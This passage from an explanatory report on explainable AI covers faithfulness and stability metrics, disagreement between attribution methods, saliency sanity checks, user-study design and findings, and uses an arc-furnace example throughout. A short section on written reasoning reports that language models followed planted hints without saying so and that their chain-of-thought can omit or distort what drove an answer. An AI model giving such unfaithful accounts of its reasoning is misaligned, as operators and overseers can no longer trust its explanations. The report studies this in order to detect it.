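Researchers can also test explanations on artificial data in which they know which features matter. They train a model on the data and measure how far the explanation overlaps with those features. Suppose only minutes 20 to 30 of a sensor's record determine the correct answer, and the explanation highlights minutes 25 to 35. The two periods share 5 of the 15 minutes they cover together, an overlap of one third. However, even an accurate model may not rely on the intended features, as Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, a study of how errors in explanations affect people's understanding. If the researchers generated the data from T2, a perfectly faithful explanation of model A, which relies on the redundant sensor, would get an overlap of zero.

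### Measuring stability

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measure stability by looking for the nearby input that changes the explanation the most:

L(x) = largest value of ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, for all x′ within a distance ε of x

The top of the fraction is the change in the explanation, and the bottom is the change in the input. A large L means that a tiny fluctuation in a reading can produce a very different explanation. In the two furnace models, raising T1 by 0.1 raises its score by 0.2 in model A and by 0.1 in model B, so L is 2 for A and 1 for B. Both explanations are perfectly faithful, and the difference in L comes from the models. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore say that no value of L is ideal for every purpose, and they use L to compare methods on the same model.

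In one set of experiments, LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations of a linear classifier, but their explanations of a neural network varied considerably between neighbouring inputs. The researchers also altered a photograph of a dog so slightly that a person could hardly see the change. The model's confidence that the dog was a bull mastiff fell from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the saliency map looked very different. Overall, methods that perturb inputs, such as LIME, were less stable than gradient-based methods, which measure how the output responds to a very small change in each input.

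These results describe the software of 2018, and averaging can reduce the problem. When Yeh and colleagues replaced an explanation with the average of the explanations for nearby inputs, the result was more stable and, in most of their tests, more faithful. But they note that an explanation that never changes would be perfectly stable and useless. If the furnace model switches from one rule to another at 11.5 megawatts, a faithful explanation has to switch too, and smoothing it could hide from the operator that she is close to that threshold.

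### A test on a simulated arc furnace

*Robustness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Process Modelling* (Kantz, Staudinger and colleagues, 2024) compares several explanation methods on an electric arc furnace, the kind of plant used as an example here. The team included engineers from the Austrian steelmaker voestalpine. Because nobody knows the exact sensitivities of a real furnace, they used a chemical simulation. They rewrote the simulation so that software could calculate how much a small change in each input would alter the result, which gave them correct values to check the explanations against for every simulated melt.

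The researchers varied six inputs, which were the power of the arc, two flows of oxygen, and the rates at which carbon, ferromanganese and solid material enter the furnace. They also recorded the temperatures of the liquid metal and slag and two measurements of the slag's composition. The models predicted the share of carbon in the finished steel. About a week of simulation produced roughly 10,000 usable melts. For comparison, the researchers also generated 5,000 samples from a simple formula with two inputs.

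They used three kinds of model: linear regression, a group of four small neural networks, and LightGBM, which combines many decision trees. To imitate poor measurements, they added increasing amounts of random noise to the training inputs, in proportion to each input's range, but left the test data clean. They repeated the procedure 50 times, each time holding back a tenth of the data for testing. All the melts from one simulation run went into either the training data or the test data, never both.

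The researchers explained the predictions with five methods. Three estimate how the output responds when an input changes: the plain gradient, the gradient averaged over ten similar melts (SmoothGrad), and a local version of accumulated local effects (ALE), which adds up the model's responses over similar melts. The other two were LIME and SHAP. The researchers multiplied every score by the input's value, rescaled the scores for each melt to run from 0 to 1, and did the same with the true sensitivities. The final score was 1 minus the average squared difference between the two, so a perfect explanation would get 1. Explanations of random data got about 0.55.

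On the simple formula, the three effect-based methods worked well when the model was accurate and the noise was low. Linear regression could not fit the formula, and its explanations were poor. LIME and SHAP failed to recover the true sensitivities even without noise.

The furnace results, reported for LightGBM, followed a similar pattern. SmoothGrad and ALE came closest to the true sensitivities, and LIME and SHAP again did worse. The SmoothGrad and ALE scores stayed fairly constant as long as the model predicted well. A small amount of noise improved the effect-based explanations, perhaps because it stopped the model from fitting irrelevant detail. More noise made the model less accurate, and its explanations then described the furnace less accurately too.

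The results do not show that SHAP is unfaithful, because Kantz and colleagues compared the explanations with the furnace rather than with the model. A faithful explanation of a bad model would get a low score in their test. They also acknowledge that their scoring favours effect-based methods, and SHAP does not measure how strongly the output would respond to a change in an input. In a linear model, an input at its average value has a SHAP score of zero, however strong its effect. If the carbon injection rate is average, SHAP can rank it last even though changing it may be the best way to adjust the steel. This defence is weaker for LIME, which is meant to describe how the model behaves near the current input.

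In one check, neural networks trained on pure noise still scored about 0.75 with the effect-based methods, though with wide variation, so a score somewhat above 0.55 is weak evidence. In practice, a SHAP chart is a poor guide for an operator deciding which control to adjust, and even a better-suited method depends on an accurate model.

### Methods that disagree

An engineer who doubts one explanation method may try a second and get a different answer. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, 21 of whom had often encountered this problem. They then compared six methods, including LIME and SHAP, on four datasets, of which two were tabular, one contained news articles and one contained images.

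The amount of disagreement varied widely. For a neural network that classified news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10 percent of the top 11 words. LIME and SHAP ranked large image patches almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. When two gradient-based methods ranked single pixels, the correlation was 0.001. In 86 percent of responses to a follow-up survey, people either resolved disagreements by an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve them.

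Some of this disagreement is harmless. SHAP and a gradient can both be faithful and still rank the carbon injection rate differently, because SHAP measures how much the rate contributed to tonight's prediction, while the gradient measures how changing the rate would affect the prediction. Sarpong and Commey argue that disagreement reveals something about the model only if the methods share the same settings, such as the baseline. They propose a ten-item checklist for researchers to report with any attribution.

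*GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement between explanation methods to inputs that interact or depend on each other, and divides the data into regions where these effects are small and the methods agree better. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which studies flood detection from radar images, points out that changing the settings of a single method can also change its explanations, and that methods can agree and all be wrong. A plant therefore cannot validate an explanation by checking that a second method gives the same result.

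### Saliency maps that ignore the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) reported the best-known failure of saliency maps. It replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, which destroys everything the network has learned, and compared the maps from before and after. A map that describes the model should change. In a linear model, for example, the gradient is the list of weights, so changing the weights changes the explanation. A second test trained the network on shuffled labels, so that there was nothing real to learn, and again checked whether the maps changed.

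*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, failed testing because their maps depended on neither the model's weights nor its training data. Such maps can look convincing because they trace the outlines of objects in the picture, which are there regardless of what the model has learned. Plain gradients and several other methods passed.

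*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) qualified this result by showing that the outcome depends on the images and the task. Guided backpropagation passed the test on pictures built to contain two objects, only one of which determined the right answer. The original failures are therefore best read as results for particular methods on particular tasks. Researchers still used randomisation tests in 2026, but Sarpong and Commey stress that these tests are a minimum requirement, since a method can pass and still be of no use for the task at hand.

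### Limits that no better software can remove

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that attribution scores can be uninformative about how flexible models, such as neural networks, behave near the current input. A user who tries to infer this behaviour from the scores may do no better than by guessing at random. The result applies to attribution methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate effects, each input's score depends only on that input's effect.

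For example, suppose a model whose only input is power predicts 1,640 °C at 12 megawatts, and its average prediction is 1,600 °C. Completeness requires the score for power to be +40, whether the predicted temperature is rising or falling with power at that point. If it is falling, a small cut in power would raise the predicted temperature. A positive score therefore does not mean that reducing the input will reduce the output, although an operator would naturally read it that way. Similarly, a score of zero does not mean that the input has no effect.

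The theorem concerns the worst case, meaning whether an inference holds for every model of a given kind. Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average in experiments with eight standard datasets. Linear models are an exception, which is one more reason to prefer a readable model where it predicts well enough. For other models, they recommend running the model many times with changed inputs. An engineer who wants to know what the furnace model predicts at 11 megawatts can enter that value and get a counterfactual without using attribution.

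The second result concerns redundant sensors. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of their overall importance can at once be faithful to the model, stay the same after retraining and put every pair of inputs in order. The proof, which they checked by computer, is short. Retraining could turn model A, 2·T1, into its mirror image, 2·T2, which is just as accurate. A faithful ranking would then switch from putting T1 first to putting T2 first. Only a tie would stay the same, and that would leave the two sensors unordered.

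Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found that 68 percent had rankings that were unstable in this way. They recommend averaging the scores over at least 25 retrained models and accepting ties between equivalent inputs. For the furnace, that would give T1 and T2 equal importance, which describes the data fairly. But if the plant runs model A, the average hides that model's dependence on T1. Averaging solves the problem for an engineer studying the process, but an operator still needs the scores of the model that is running, recalculated each time the supplier retrains it.

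### Written reasoning

Language models can explain their answers by writing out their reasoning first. An operator may find this text easier to follow than any chart, but it is only a partial record of the computation. In earlier tests, researchers added a hint to a question, such as an expert's supposed answer, and models often followed the hint without mentioning it. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews this work, including one finding that models trained to reason at length were much more faithful than others, though that test used only one kind of hint. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), Du, Hoyle and colleagues examined single steps in the reasoning of small models on mathematics problems. They had the model finish its answer 50 times from each step and counted how often it reached its original conclusion. In one problem, two steps looked like the same kind of routine self-check,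 but one had no effect and the other raised the chance of reaching that conclusion from about 52 to 94 percent. Other language models, asked to pick out the important steps from the text, did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of what was possible. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) compares the text with the model's internal states, because the text may omit or distort what influenced the answer. If a control-room assistant writes that it recommends a power cut because the roof is hot, the operator can check the roof temperature against the sensors, but she has no assurance that it produced the recommendation.

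## How a user study of explanations is designed, and how often one is done

Computer tests can show that a chart of scores describes the furnace model correctly, but it takes a user study to show that an operator understands the chart or makes better decisions with it. In a user study, people work with explanations while researchers measure what they do.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sort evaluations by who takes part and how realistic the task is. Functionally grounded evaluation involves no participants, so researchers compute a stand-in for explanation quality, such as the number of rules in a list or the area under a deletion curve. In human-grounded evaluation, lay people do a simplified task. In application-grounded evaluation, domain experts do the real task or a shortened version of it.

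For the furnace model, a functionally grounded evaluation might be a deletion test on a thousand past melts. In a human-grounded evaluation, people recruited online might look at a few readings and a SHAP chart and predict whether the alarm will sound. In an application-grounded evaluation, furnace operators might use a training simulator to decide whether to accept a proposed power cut. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes a real application-grounded experiment with fraud analysts at the company Feedzai. The analysts judged past online purchases, so the researchers already knew which ones were fraudulent. The researchers measured how well the analysts performed when given different explanations and compared the results to a baseline.

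Tests without people cost little and suit methods that are still immature or experiments that would be unethical, such as testing an unfinished explanation on a working furnace. But Doshi-Velez and Kim consider them most appropriate after experiments have shown that people can understand the general type of model or explanation. Lay participants are easier to recruit than experts, and studies with them can answer general questions, such as which format people understand best under severe time pressure. The simplified task they are given has to preserve whatever makes the real one difficult, and it is still unclear which features those are. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that limited time is one, so a study without a time limit may leave out the main difficulty of working in a control room.

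Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, review some researchers' objections to relying on user studies. One is that participants favour simple explanations that match their expectations, which penalises methods that describe the model more accurately. This is a good reason to check by computer first whether an explanation is faithful to the model, and not to judge it by people's preferences. The objection is weaker when participants do a task with a correct answer, such as predicting the model's output, because those who believe a plausible but false explanation will make wrong predictions.

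### From a claim to a set of conditions

A study starts with a claim about what the explanation is for. Jessica Hullman, in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, writes that the field has never established this well. "SHAP charts help operators" is too vague to test. A testable version is that furnace operators who see SHAP scores make correct decisions about proposed power cuts more often than operators who see only the forecast.

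The participants should be the people the claim is about, or the researchers should justify using someone else. Researchers should also ask participants about their technical background. Peters and Carman note in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* that people who know AI or computer science have repeatedly responded to explanations differently than others do, partly because they may have seen charts like those in the explanations before.

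Participants also have to understand the task. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, the study of agents that play Ms. Pac-Man, started with two questions about the survey and removed anyone who got both wrong. It also asked a question about each explanation method before testing people on it. Such checks help researchers distinguish a confusing explanation from a confusing survey. But the remaining participants may understand the explanations better than the people who will use them, because a plant cannot take operators off shift for misreading a chart.

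Next, the researchers choose the conditions to compare. For the furnace, one group might see only the forecast, another the forecast with SHAP scores, and a third the forecast with a different kind of explanation, such as a counterfactual. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend also comparing against explanations written by people, which would show how much an experienced colleague could help.

Another group should see a placebo explanation, which looks like an explanation but carries no information about the model. Suppose operators decide correctly in 65 percent of cases with the forecast alone, 72 percent with a placebo and 75 percent with SHAP scores. Of the 10-point improvement with SHAP, 7 points came from having an extra panel to look at and only 3 from the scores. Without the placebo group, the researchers would credit all 10 points to SHAP.

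A good placebo is hard to design. Random scores would look convincing but could lead operators to check the wrong sensor, which would make the real explanation look better than it is. A sentence such as "The model used tonight's sensor readings to make this forecast" wouldn't mislead them, but it is shorter than a chart and easier to ignore. Researchers could use both and see whether the results agree.

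Finally, the researchers either assign each person to one condition at random or show everyone all the conditions. The Ms. Pac-Man study did the latter with 100 participants and four explanation methods, presenting the methods and questions in random order so that practice and tiredness would not favour any method. Each participant answered four questions per method, which gave 400 answers for each. With this design, people may carry over what they learn from one condition to the next. An operator who has seen a chart expose a drifting roof sensor may check that sensor in later cases without a chart. The Ms. Pac-Man study also had no condition without an explanation, so it cannot show how much people could have worked out from the game screen alone. It instead compared accuracy with the 25 percent expected from guessing among four goals.

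### What each measure can show

*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) sorts 97 papers with user studies by what they measured: trust, understanding, usability, or the joint performance of the person and the AI. An explanation can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

Forward simulation measures understanding by having participants predict the AI's output, right or wrong, from the input and the explanation. The title of an evaluation framework by Colin, Fel and colleagues, *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, sums up the reasoning. But some explanations reveal the output. A participant who knows the average forecast can add the SHAP scores to it and get the model's forecast without understanding the model. A safer test lets participants study explanations of some melts and then predict the output for new melts without explanations.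 Even a perfect score shows only that a participant can predict the model's output, and she may correctly predict an alarm without realising that it is false.

For an agent, the equivalent task is predicting its next action. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, note that this prediction is easy to check but may also be easy to guess. The task is awkward when the agent chooses from a continuous range, such as any power setting, and it reveals little about a plan that takes hundreds of steps. In counterfactual simulation, the participant says what would have to change for the system to do something else, which is closer to an operator's problem.

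Goal identification tests whether people understand an agent's behaviour over a longer period. Researchers train several agents on different reward functions, show participants an explanation of one agent's behaviour, and ask them to pick its goal from a short list. The researchers know the correct answer because they wrote the reward function. The test is easier than the real problem in this respect, because a furnace operator isn't given a list that includes the right goal. Researchers can also ask about the agent's goal for the next few steps, but Gyevnar and Towers know of no objective way to establish the true answer.

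Researchers cannot use these tests to fairly judge explanations that contain the answer. This excludes explanations that state the next action from next-action prediction, most counterfactual explanations from counterfactual simulation, and statements of the goal from goal identification. To find out whether such information is useful, researchers need a different task, such as finding a fault or deciding whether to intervene.

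In a fault-finding test, researchers plant a fault, for example by adding 40 degrees to the roof sensor's reading, and count how often participants notice it. They also need to count false alarms, because a participant who reported a fault in every melt would catch every planted one. This test comes close to what engineers do in a safety review. It is less informative about how operators perform on a night shift, because participants told to look for faults are more alert than an operator whose system has been right all month.

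Researchers need more than overall accuracy to measure appropriate reliance. Suppose the agent gives advice on 20 melts and is wrong on 6.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right advice accepted | 14 of 14 | 10 of 14 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Correct decisions | 14 of 20 (70%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |

Operator A accepts everything, while operator B catches most of the errors but also rejects good advice. If accepting wrong advice damages the furnace and rejecting good advice only wastes electricity, operator B is much safer, so researchers should report both how often participants accept wrong advice and how often they reject good advice. If the real agent is wrong once in 100 recommendations, a participant would need about 600 cases to see 6 errors. Researchers therefore usually make errors more frequent than in real use, which may make participants more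 suspicious than they would be at work.

Workload matters because reading an explanation takes attention away from the process. Researchers can ask people to rate their effort, or give them a second task, such as acknowledging alarms, and count the alarms they miss. They can also time the answers, although Gyevnar and Towers describe response time as very noisy. A quick answer may mean the explanation was clear or the participant ignored it. None of these measures shows whether the decision was right.

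The easiest approach is to ask people how much they trust the system, how satisfied they are, or how well they understood the explanation. In their survey of explainable reinforcement learning, Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) warn that researchers must test whether explanations are useful as well as whether people believe they are. In the Ms. Pac-Man study, participants' ratings of their own understanding did not correlate with their accuracy. Ratings are still worth collecting, since an operator who dislikes an explanation panel may never open it, but a higher trust rating is desirable only if the system deserves more trust.

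*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) classifies 41 of 82 studies as purely quantitative. This category includes questionnaires with rating scales, so a quantitative study may measure only opinions. Another 10 studies used only qualitative methods, such as interviews, and 31 combined the two. The combined studies covered almost seven properties of explanations on average, compared with about four in the quantitative ones. Unlike scores, interviews can reveal why an explanation failed.

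### How many people a study needs

A study that is too small will often miss a real improvement. By convention, researchers accept a 5 percent risk of finding a difference when none exists, and want at least an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. That chance is called the study's power. For a comparison of two groups, the number of people needed in each is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ / δ)²

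The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 percent risk and the 80 percent power. δ is the difference to detect, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much participants' scores vary. Suppose mean accuracy is 65 percent without explanations, the researchers want to detect a rise to 75 percent, and the standard deviation is 20 percentage points. Then n = 2 × 7.84 × (20/10)², or about 63 people per group. A more exact calculation, which accounts for estimating the standard deviation from the data, gives 64. With only 20 per group, the study would miss this improvement about two times in three, so finding no significant difference would be only weak evidence that the explanations didn't help.

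Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of people needed. Detecting the 3-point difference between SHAP and the placebo in the earlier example would take about 700 people per group. That may be one reason researchers leave placebos out, but without one they cannot tell what caused an improvement.

The number of cases each person judges also matters. The score of someone whose true accuracy is 65 percent will vary by about 24 points through luck if she judges 4 melts, but by about 11 points if she judges 20. Longer sessions therefore reduce the standard deviation of scores, until people get tired. They do not replace more participants, because if 64 people judge 20 melts each, the analysis must account for the 1,280 answers coming from only 64 people.

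Showing every participant both conditions can reduce the number of people needed further, because each person is compared with herself. If accuracy in the two conditions has a correlation of 0.5, about 34 people in total are enough to detect the 10-point rise. A plant with only 12 furnace operators could use the same design, but the difference would have to be about 18 points for the study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

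Before collecting data, researchers can preregister the study by publishing the claim, the main measure, the sample size, the rules for excluding participants and the planned analysis. Without preregistration, they can measure many things and report whichever looks best. With ten independent measures and an explanation that has no effect, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the 5 percent level is about 40 percent. The report should give the size of the improvement and its uncertainty. Peters and Carman point out that a very large sample can make a difference statistically significant even when it is too small to matter in practice.

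### How often researchers test explanations on people

The lowest estimate comes from Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They searched Scopus with a professional librarian and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. They then read the 253 papers containing terms that suggested an evaluation with people, and found that 128 had done one, or 0.7 percent of the 18,254. Suh told MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where she works, that the team had expected 30 or 40 percent.

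The true share is probably higher, because the researchers counted the 18,001 papers that did not match their filter as untested without reading them. The filter searched only titles and abstracts, looking for a word such as "human" or "user" shortly before a word such as "experiment", "evaluation" or "feedback". Its word list did not include "study", so it would have missed an abstract that mentioned only "a user study with 40 operators".

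The figure of 0.7 percent is best read as a minimum, because other reviews confirm that the filter missed many studies. In *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025) analysed 607 explainable AI papers with user studies, almost five times as many as Suh and colleagues found. If all 607 were among the 18,254 papers, the share would be 3.3 percent, and there may be more that neither team found. Suh and colleagues allow for a large error and note that even a tenfold increase would bring the share only to 7 percent. Some of the 18,254 papers use explanations for scientific discovery and may not need a user study, though Suh and colleagues think these are a small minority.

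Nauta and colleagues covered fewer papers but read the main text of each. They examined 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of these, 22 percent included a user study, and the share stayed around 20 percent over the years. A third of the papers offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning examples that looked reasonable. Only 23 percent of the papers with a user study ran it with domain experts, or about 5 percent of all 312.

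The share is similar for agents. Milani and colleagues found user studies in 12 of the 49 papers in their survey, or 24 percent. An earlier review that Suh and colleagues cite found user testing in 8 of 25 papers on explainable reinforcement learning.

Among papers that introduce a new method, the share that include a user study is therefore better estimated at about one in five than at 0.7 percent. Later researchers often test popular methods such as SHAP, so neither figure gives the share of methods ever tested with users. A company that buys a newer method is less likely to find a user study of it.

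### The quality of the studies

Many of the existing studies cannot support a strong conclusion. Pičulin and colleagues report that most of the studies in the 607 papers they reviewed had no baseline or no placebo explanation, were hard to reproduce, or did not discuss their limitations. Most also had participants and conditions that bore little resemblance to real ones. A study without a baseline might find that operators using SHAP decided correctly in 75 percent of cases, but it could not show whether they would have done equally well without SHAP.

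Suh and colleagues found more basic problems in the 128 papers counted in the 0.7 percent as having a human evaluation. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and three gave only an approximate number. Some had only two or three experts as participants, and many used college students even though the intended users were pilots, doctors or other specialists. In many evaluations, researchers only asked participants whether they thought the system was explainable, or which of two explanations was better when one was clearly worse, for instance because it contained grammatical errors.

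Peters and Carman reviewed 220 user studies published between 2012 and July 2022, and 88.2 percent gave no reason for their sample size. Among the 126 purely quantitative studies, 88.1 percent reported no power analysis, the calculation that gives 64 people per group in the furnace example. Studies that justified their sample size tended to have larger samples. Only 6.4 percent of the 220 were aimed solely at domain experts, while 69.1 percent were aimed solely at lay users. Of the lay-user studies, 70.4 percent showed no sign that the researchers had asked participants about their technical background.

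Peters and Carman also found that 68.2 percent of the papers drew conclusions that went beyond the people they had studied. One example is "People prefer item-centric but not user-centric or socio-centric explanations", where the evidence showed only what the participants preferred. They counted a paper if it contained even one broad sentence like this, including when the paper qualified it elsewhere, so some of these papers may only have been loosely worded. But a plant manager who reads that "users" understand an explanation could easily assume that this includes her operators.

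The same problem arises between countries. *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (2024) found that 56 of the 82 papers that sampled people from a single country or region did not restrict their conclusions to that population. Papers with unrestricted conclusions did not sample significantly more countries than the others. The Ms. Pac-Man study recruited only native English speakers from North America and the UK, so a steelworks in Inner Mongolia would have to test its own operators to find out whether they interpret an explanation the same way.

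## What user studies have found about understanding and reliance

Researchers who rank explanation methods by computed faithfulness scores usually assume that more faithful explanations help people understand the model better. Baer and colleagues tested this assumption by degrading an explanation in controlled steps and measuring how well people could predict an AI's decisions.

### How faithful an explanation has to be

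The 200 participants lived in the UK or the US and had at least a bachelor's degree. Each looked at a series of jagged lines and predicted whether an AI would sort each line into class A or class B. The answer depended on one short stretch, 30 points out of 200, which had a peak in class A and a valley in class B. Random peaks and valleys of similar size ran along the whole line, so people could not find the right stretch by eye. They needed the explanation, a coloured band drawn to look like a feature attribution. The researchers had written the sorting rule themselves instead of using a real AI, so they knew the correct explanation and could make the one they showed wrong by an exact amount.

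They did this by sliding the band sideways. One group saw it in the right place, while for the other three groups only 85, 70 or 55 percent of the band covered the stretch that mattered. Everyone practised predicting the AI's answers on 20 lines, learning its answer after each one, and then predicted its answers for 20 more without feedback. Random guesses would be right half the time.

| Share of the band in the right place | Average accuracy | People who could name the rule |
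| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

When the band was 70 or 55 percent correct, people did little better than guessing. The drop from 70 to 55 percent made almost no difference, and the researchers could rule out an extra loss of 10 points or more. The result at 85 percent is inconclusive, because the true effect compared with a perfect explanation could be anything from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 2. A supplier therefore cannot cite this study to argue that a mostly faithful explanation is good enough. An engineer also cannot use the table to interpret a deletion score, because the table's percentages measure overlap with a known answer, and nobody has established how the two scales relate.

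The average of 69 percent with a perfect explanation combines two very different groups. Of the 51 people who saw the band in the right place, 23 predicted at least 80 percent of the answers correctly, while many of the others stayed close to chance. When the band was 70 or 55 percent correct, nobody scored above 75 percent. So errors in the explanation mostly reduced the number of people who worked out the rule. A plant that looked only at its operators' average score could miss that half of them had learned nothing from the chart.

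Baer and colleagues cannot say why so many people failed with a perfect explanation, but the design suggests that they may have failed because the band showed them where to look but not what to look for. On the furnace, the equivalent would be a chart that highlights minutes 20 to 30 of the power record but doesn't show the operator that a dip there, rather than a peak, sets off the alarm. When the researchers asked what pattern the AI used, 23 of the 200 people described only the coloured areas, not the line underneath.

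Some people could also predict the AI without being able to explain it. Of the 23 high scorers who were given a perfect explanation, 12 named the correct rule, 9 named a wrong one and 2 reported no pattern. Abstract shapes are hard to put into words, so some of the 9 may have known more than they wrote. Still, an operator who predicts alarms well could pass on the wrong rule to the next shift.

Participants' ratings of the explanations were a poor guide to how accurately they predicted. With a fully correct band, people who rated the explanations more highly predicted somewhat better, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.43. In the other groups, most of the correlations were close to zero. In the group with the worst explanations, 37 percent agreed that they understood how the AI worked. This is a problem for a plant that surveys its operators, because the ratings were related to accuracy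 only when the explanations were fully correct, and the plant cannot know whether its own explanations are.

Every group in the study saw some explanation, so the results do not show whether a misplaced band was merely useless or drew attention away from the right place. The researchers also chose a task in which participants had no relevant knowledge. Furnace operators do know their process, so they might notice that an explanation makes no sense, or might trust a wrong one because it matches what they expect. The simulated AI was always right, so the results do not cover cases where it is wrong, as with the drifted roof sensor. Baer and colleagues leave such cases to future work.

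### Counterfactuals and saliency maps

A counterfactual might do better than an attribution if the attribution's weakness is that it doesn't show what to look for. A counterfactual usually gives a single value, such as 11 megawatts, but an interval counterfactual gives a range, such as 10.4 to 11.3 megawatts. An operator could choose the value in that range that suits production best.

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, compared point and interval counterfactuals with feature importance scores and with no explanation. They randomly assigned 236 people to these four conditions and asked them to estimate house prices with help from an AI. In the first round, participants saw the details of each house, the AI's prediction and, except in the control group, an explanation. Only the group with interval counterfactuals came significantly closer to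 the true prices than the control group. The groups with point counterfactuals (p = 0.08) and importance scores (p = 0.16) also came closer, but these differences were not statistically significant.

A direct comparison between the types of explanation found no significant difference, so the data do not support the abstract's conclusion that interval explanations are clearly superior. One group beat the control group and another narrowly failed to, but this does not establish that the first group beat the second.

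Participants also probably did not understand the model better. In the second round, the researchers hid the AI's prediction and asked participants to guess it. No group did significantly better than any other, even though one had never seen an explanation. The gain in the first round may have come from participants staying closer to the AI's predictions, which were usually better than their own. In the third round, participants could let the AI set the price, and those who had seen interval counterfactuals did so significantly more often than the control group. But when the researchers hid three of the ten facts about a house, all four groups relied on the AI for most houses, and the difference disappeared.

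Researchers have studied saliency maps for longer. In experiments by Colin, Fel and colleagues, participants saw pictures with a map and the model's answer, then predicted the model's answers for new pictures. A control group saw placebo maps. In their review of this work, Baer and colleagues report no clear link between a method's faithfulness score and how well people predicted. For some sets of pictures, more faithful maps went with worse predictions, perhaps because they were more complicated to read. In the doctoral thesis *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) concludes that such maps helped people little in complex cases but were good enough to reveal a bias in simple ones. One of the two explanations Fel considers is that a map shows which part of a picture the model uses but not what it detects there, information that the coloured band also lacked.

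Pictures are a lenient test of explanations, because people can often recognise the object without help. Baer and colleagues mention a study by Nguyen and colleagues in which participants often succeeded even though the maps highlighted the wrong place. But wrong explanations can still do harm. In an experiment by Morrison and colleagues, misleading explanations made people worse at identifying birds, especially non-experts. Spitzer and colleagues found that people who had worked with incorrect explanations of architectural styles also did worse when they later classified buildings alone. A furnace operator given incorrect explanations might likewise repeat the errors in them when the system is switched off.

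### Agreement with good and bad advice

An operator needs to understand a model mainly so that she can decide when to follow it. An explanation can make all of the model's advice more convincing, which changes her decisions without improving them. The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose the furnace agent advises on 100 melts and is right on 80 of them.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
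| --- | --- | --- |
| Right advice accepted | 64 of 80 | 74 of 80 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 12 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 76 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

With the explanation, the operator catches 6 errors instead of 12, although the last row alone would suggest that the explanation was a success. She has not become better at telling good advice from bad. Her score rises because she accepts 88 recommendations instead of 72, and most of the advice is right. She would also have scored 80 by accepting every recommendation without reading anything.

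With the explanation, she accepts 6 more pieces of wrong advice and rejects 10 fewer pieces of right advice. The plant is worse off if wrongly accepting advice does more than 10/6, or about 1.7 times, as much harm as wrongly rejecting it. On a furnace, the ratio is likely to be far higher.

*Is That Clear?* (2026) summarises earlier experiments, which repeatedly found that explanations made people accept more of an AI's recommendations, both correct and incorrect, without improving the joint performance of person and AI. One proposed reason is that people do not weigh what an explanation contains. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a paper critical of the whole field, cites the conclusion of one experiment that people take the mere presence of an explanation as a general sign of competence. If so, a faithful chart and a meaningless one could increase reliance by similar amounts, and only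 a study with a placebo explanation could show whether the content made a difference.

Designers can counter over-reliance by making people think before they see or accept the advice, for instance by asking them to commit to an answer first. *Is That Clear?* reviews research in which such measures reduced over-reliance, but participants liked them less. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* cites an experiment in which people facing wrong predictions did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. If a plant let its operators vote on an explanation panel, they could end up choosing the one that helps them catch the fewest errors.

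### What explanations add on average

A single experiment can be misleading, so researchers pool results from many in a meta-analysis. They express each result as a standardised difference, g, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If operators' accuracy has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a g of 0.5 means a gain of 10 points.

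Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 studies in which people chose between fixed options. People who had AI advice and an explanation did better than people with no help (g = 0.52), but that difference combines the effects of the advice and the explanation. To isolate the effect of the explanation, Haag compared 7,706 people who all had AI advice, only some of whom also saw reasons for it. Those who saw reasons did slightly better (g = 0.09, 95% CI 0.01 to 0.16).

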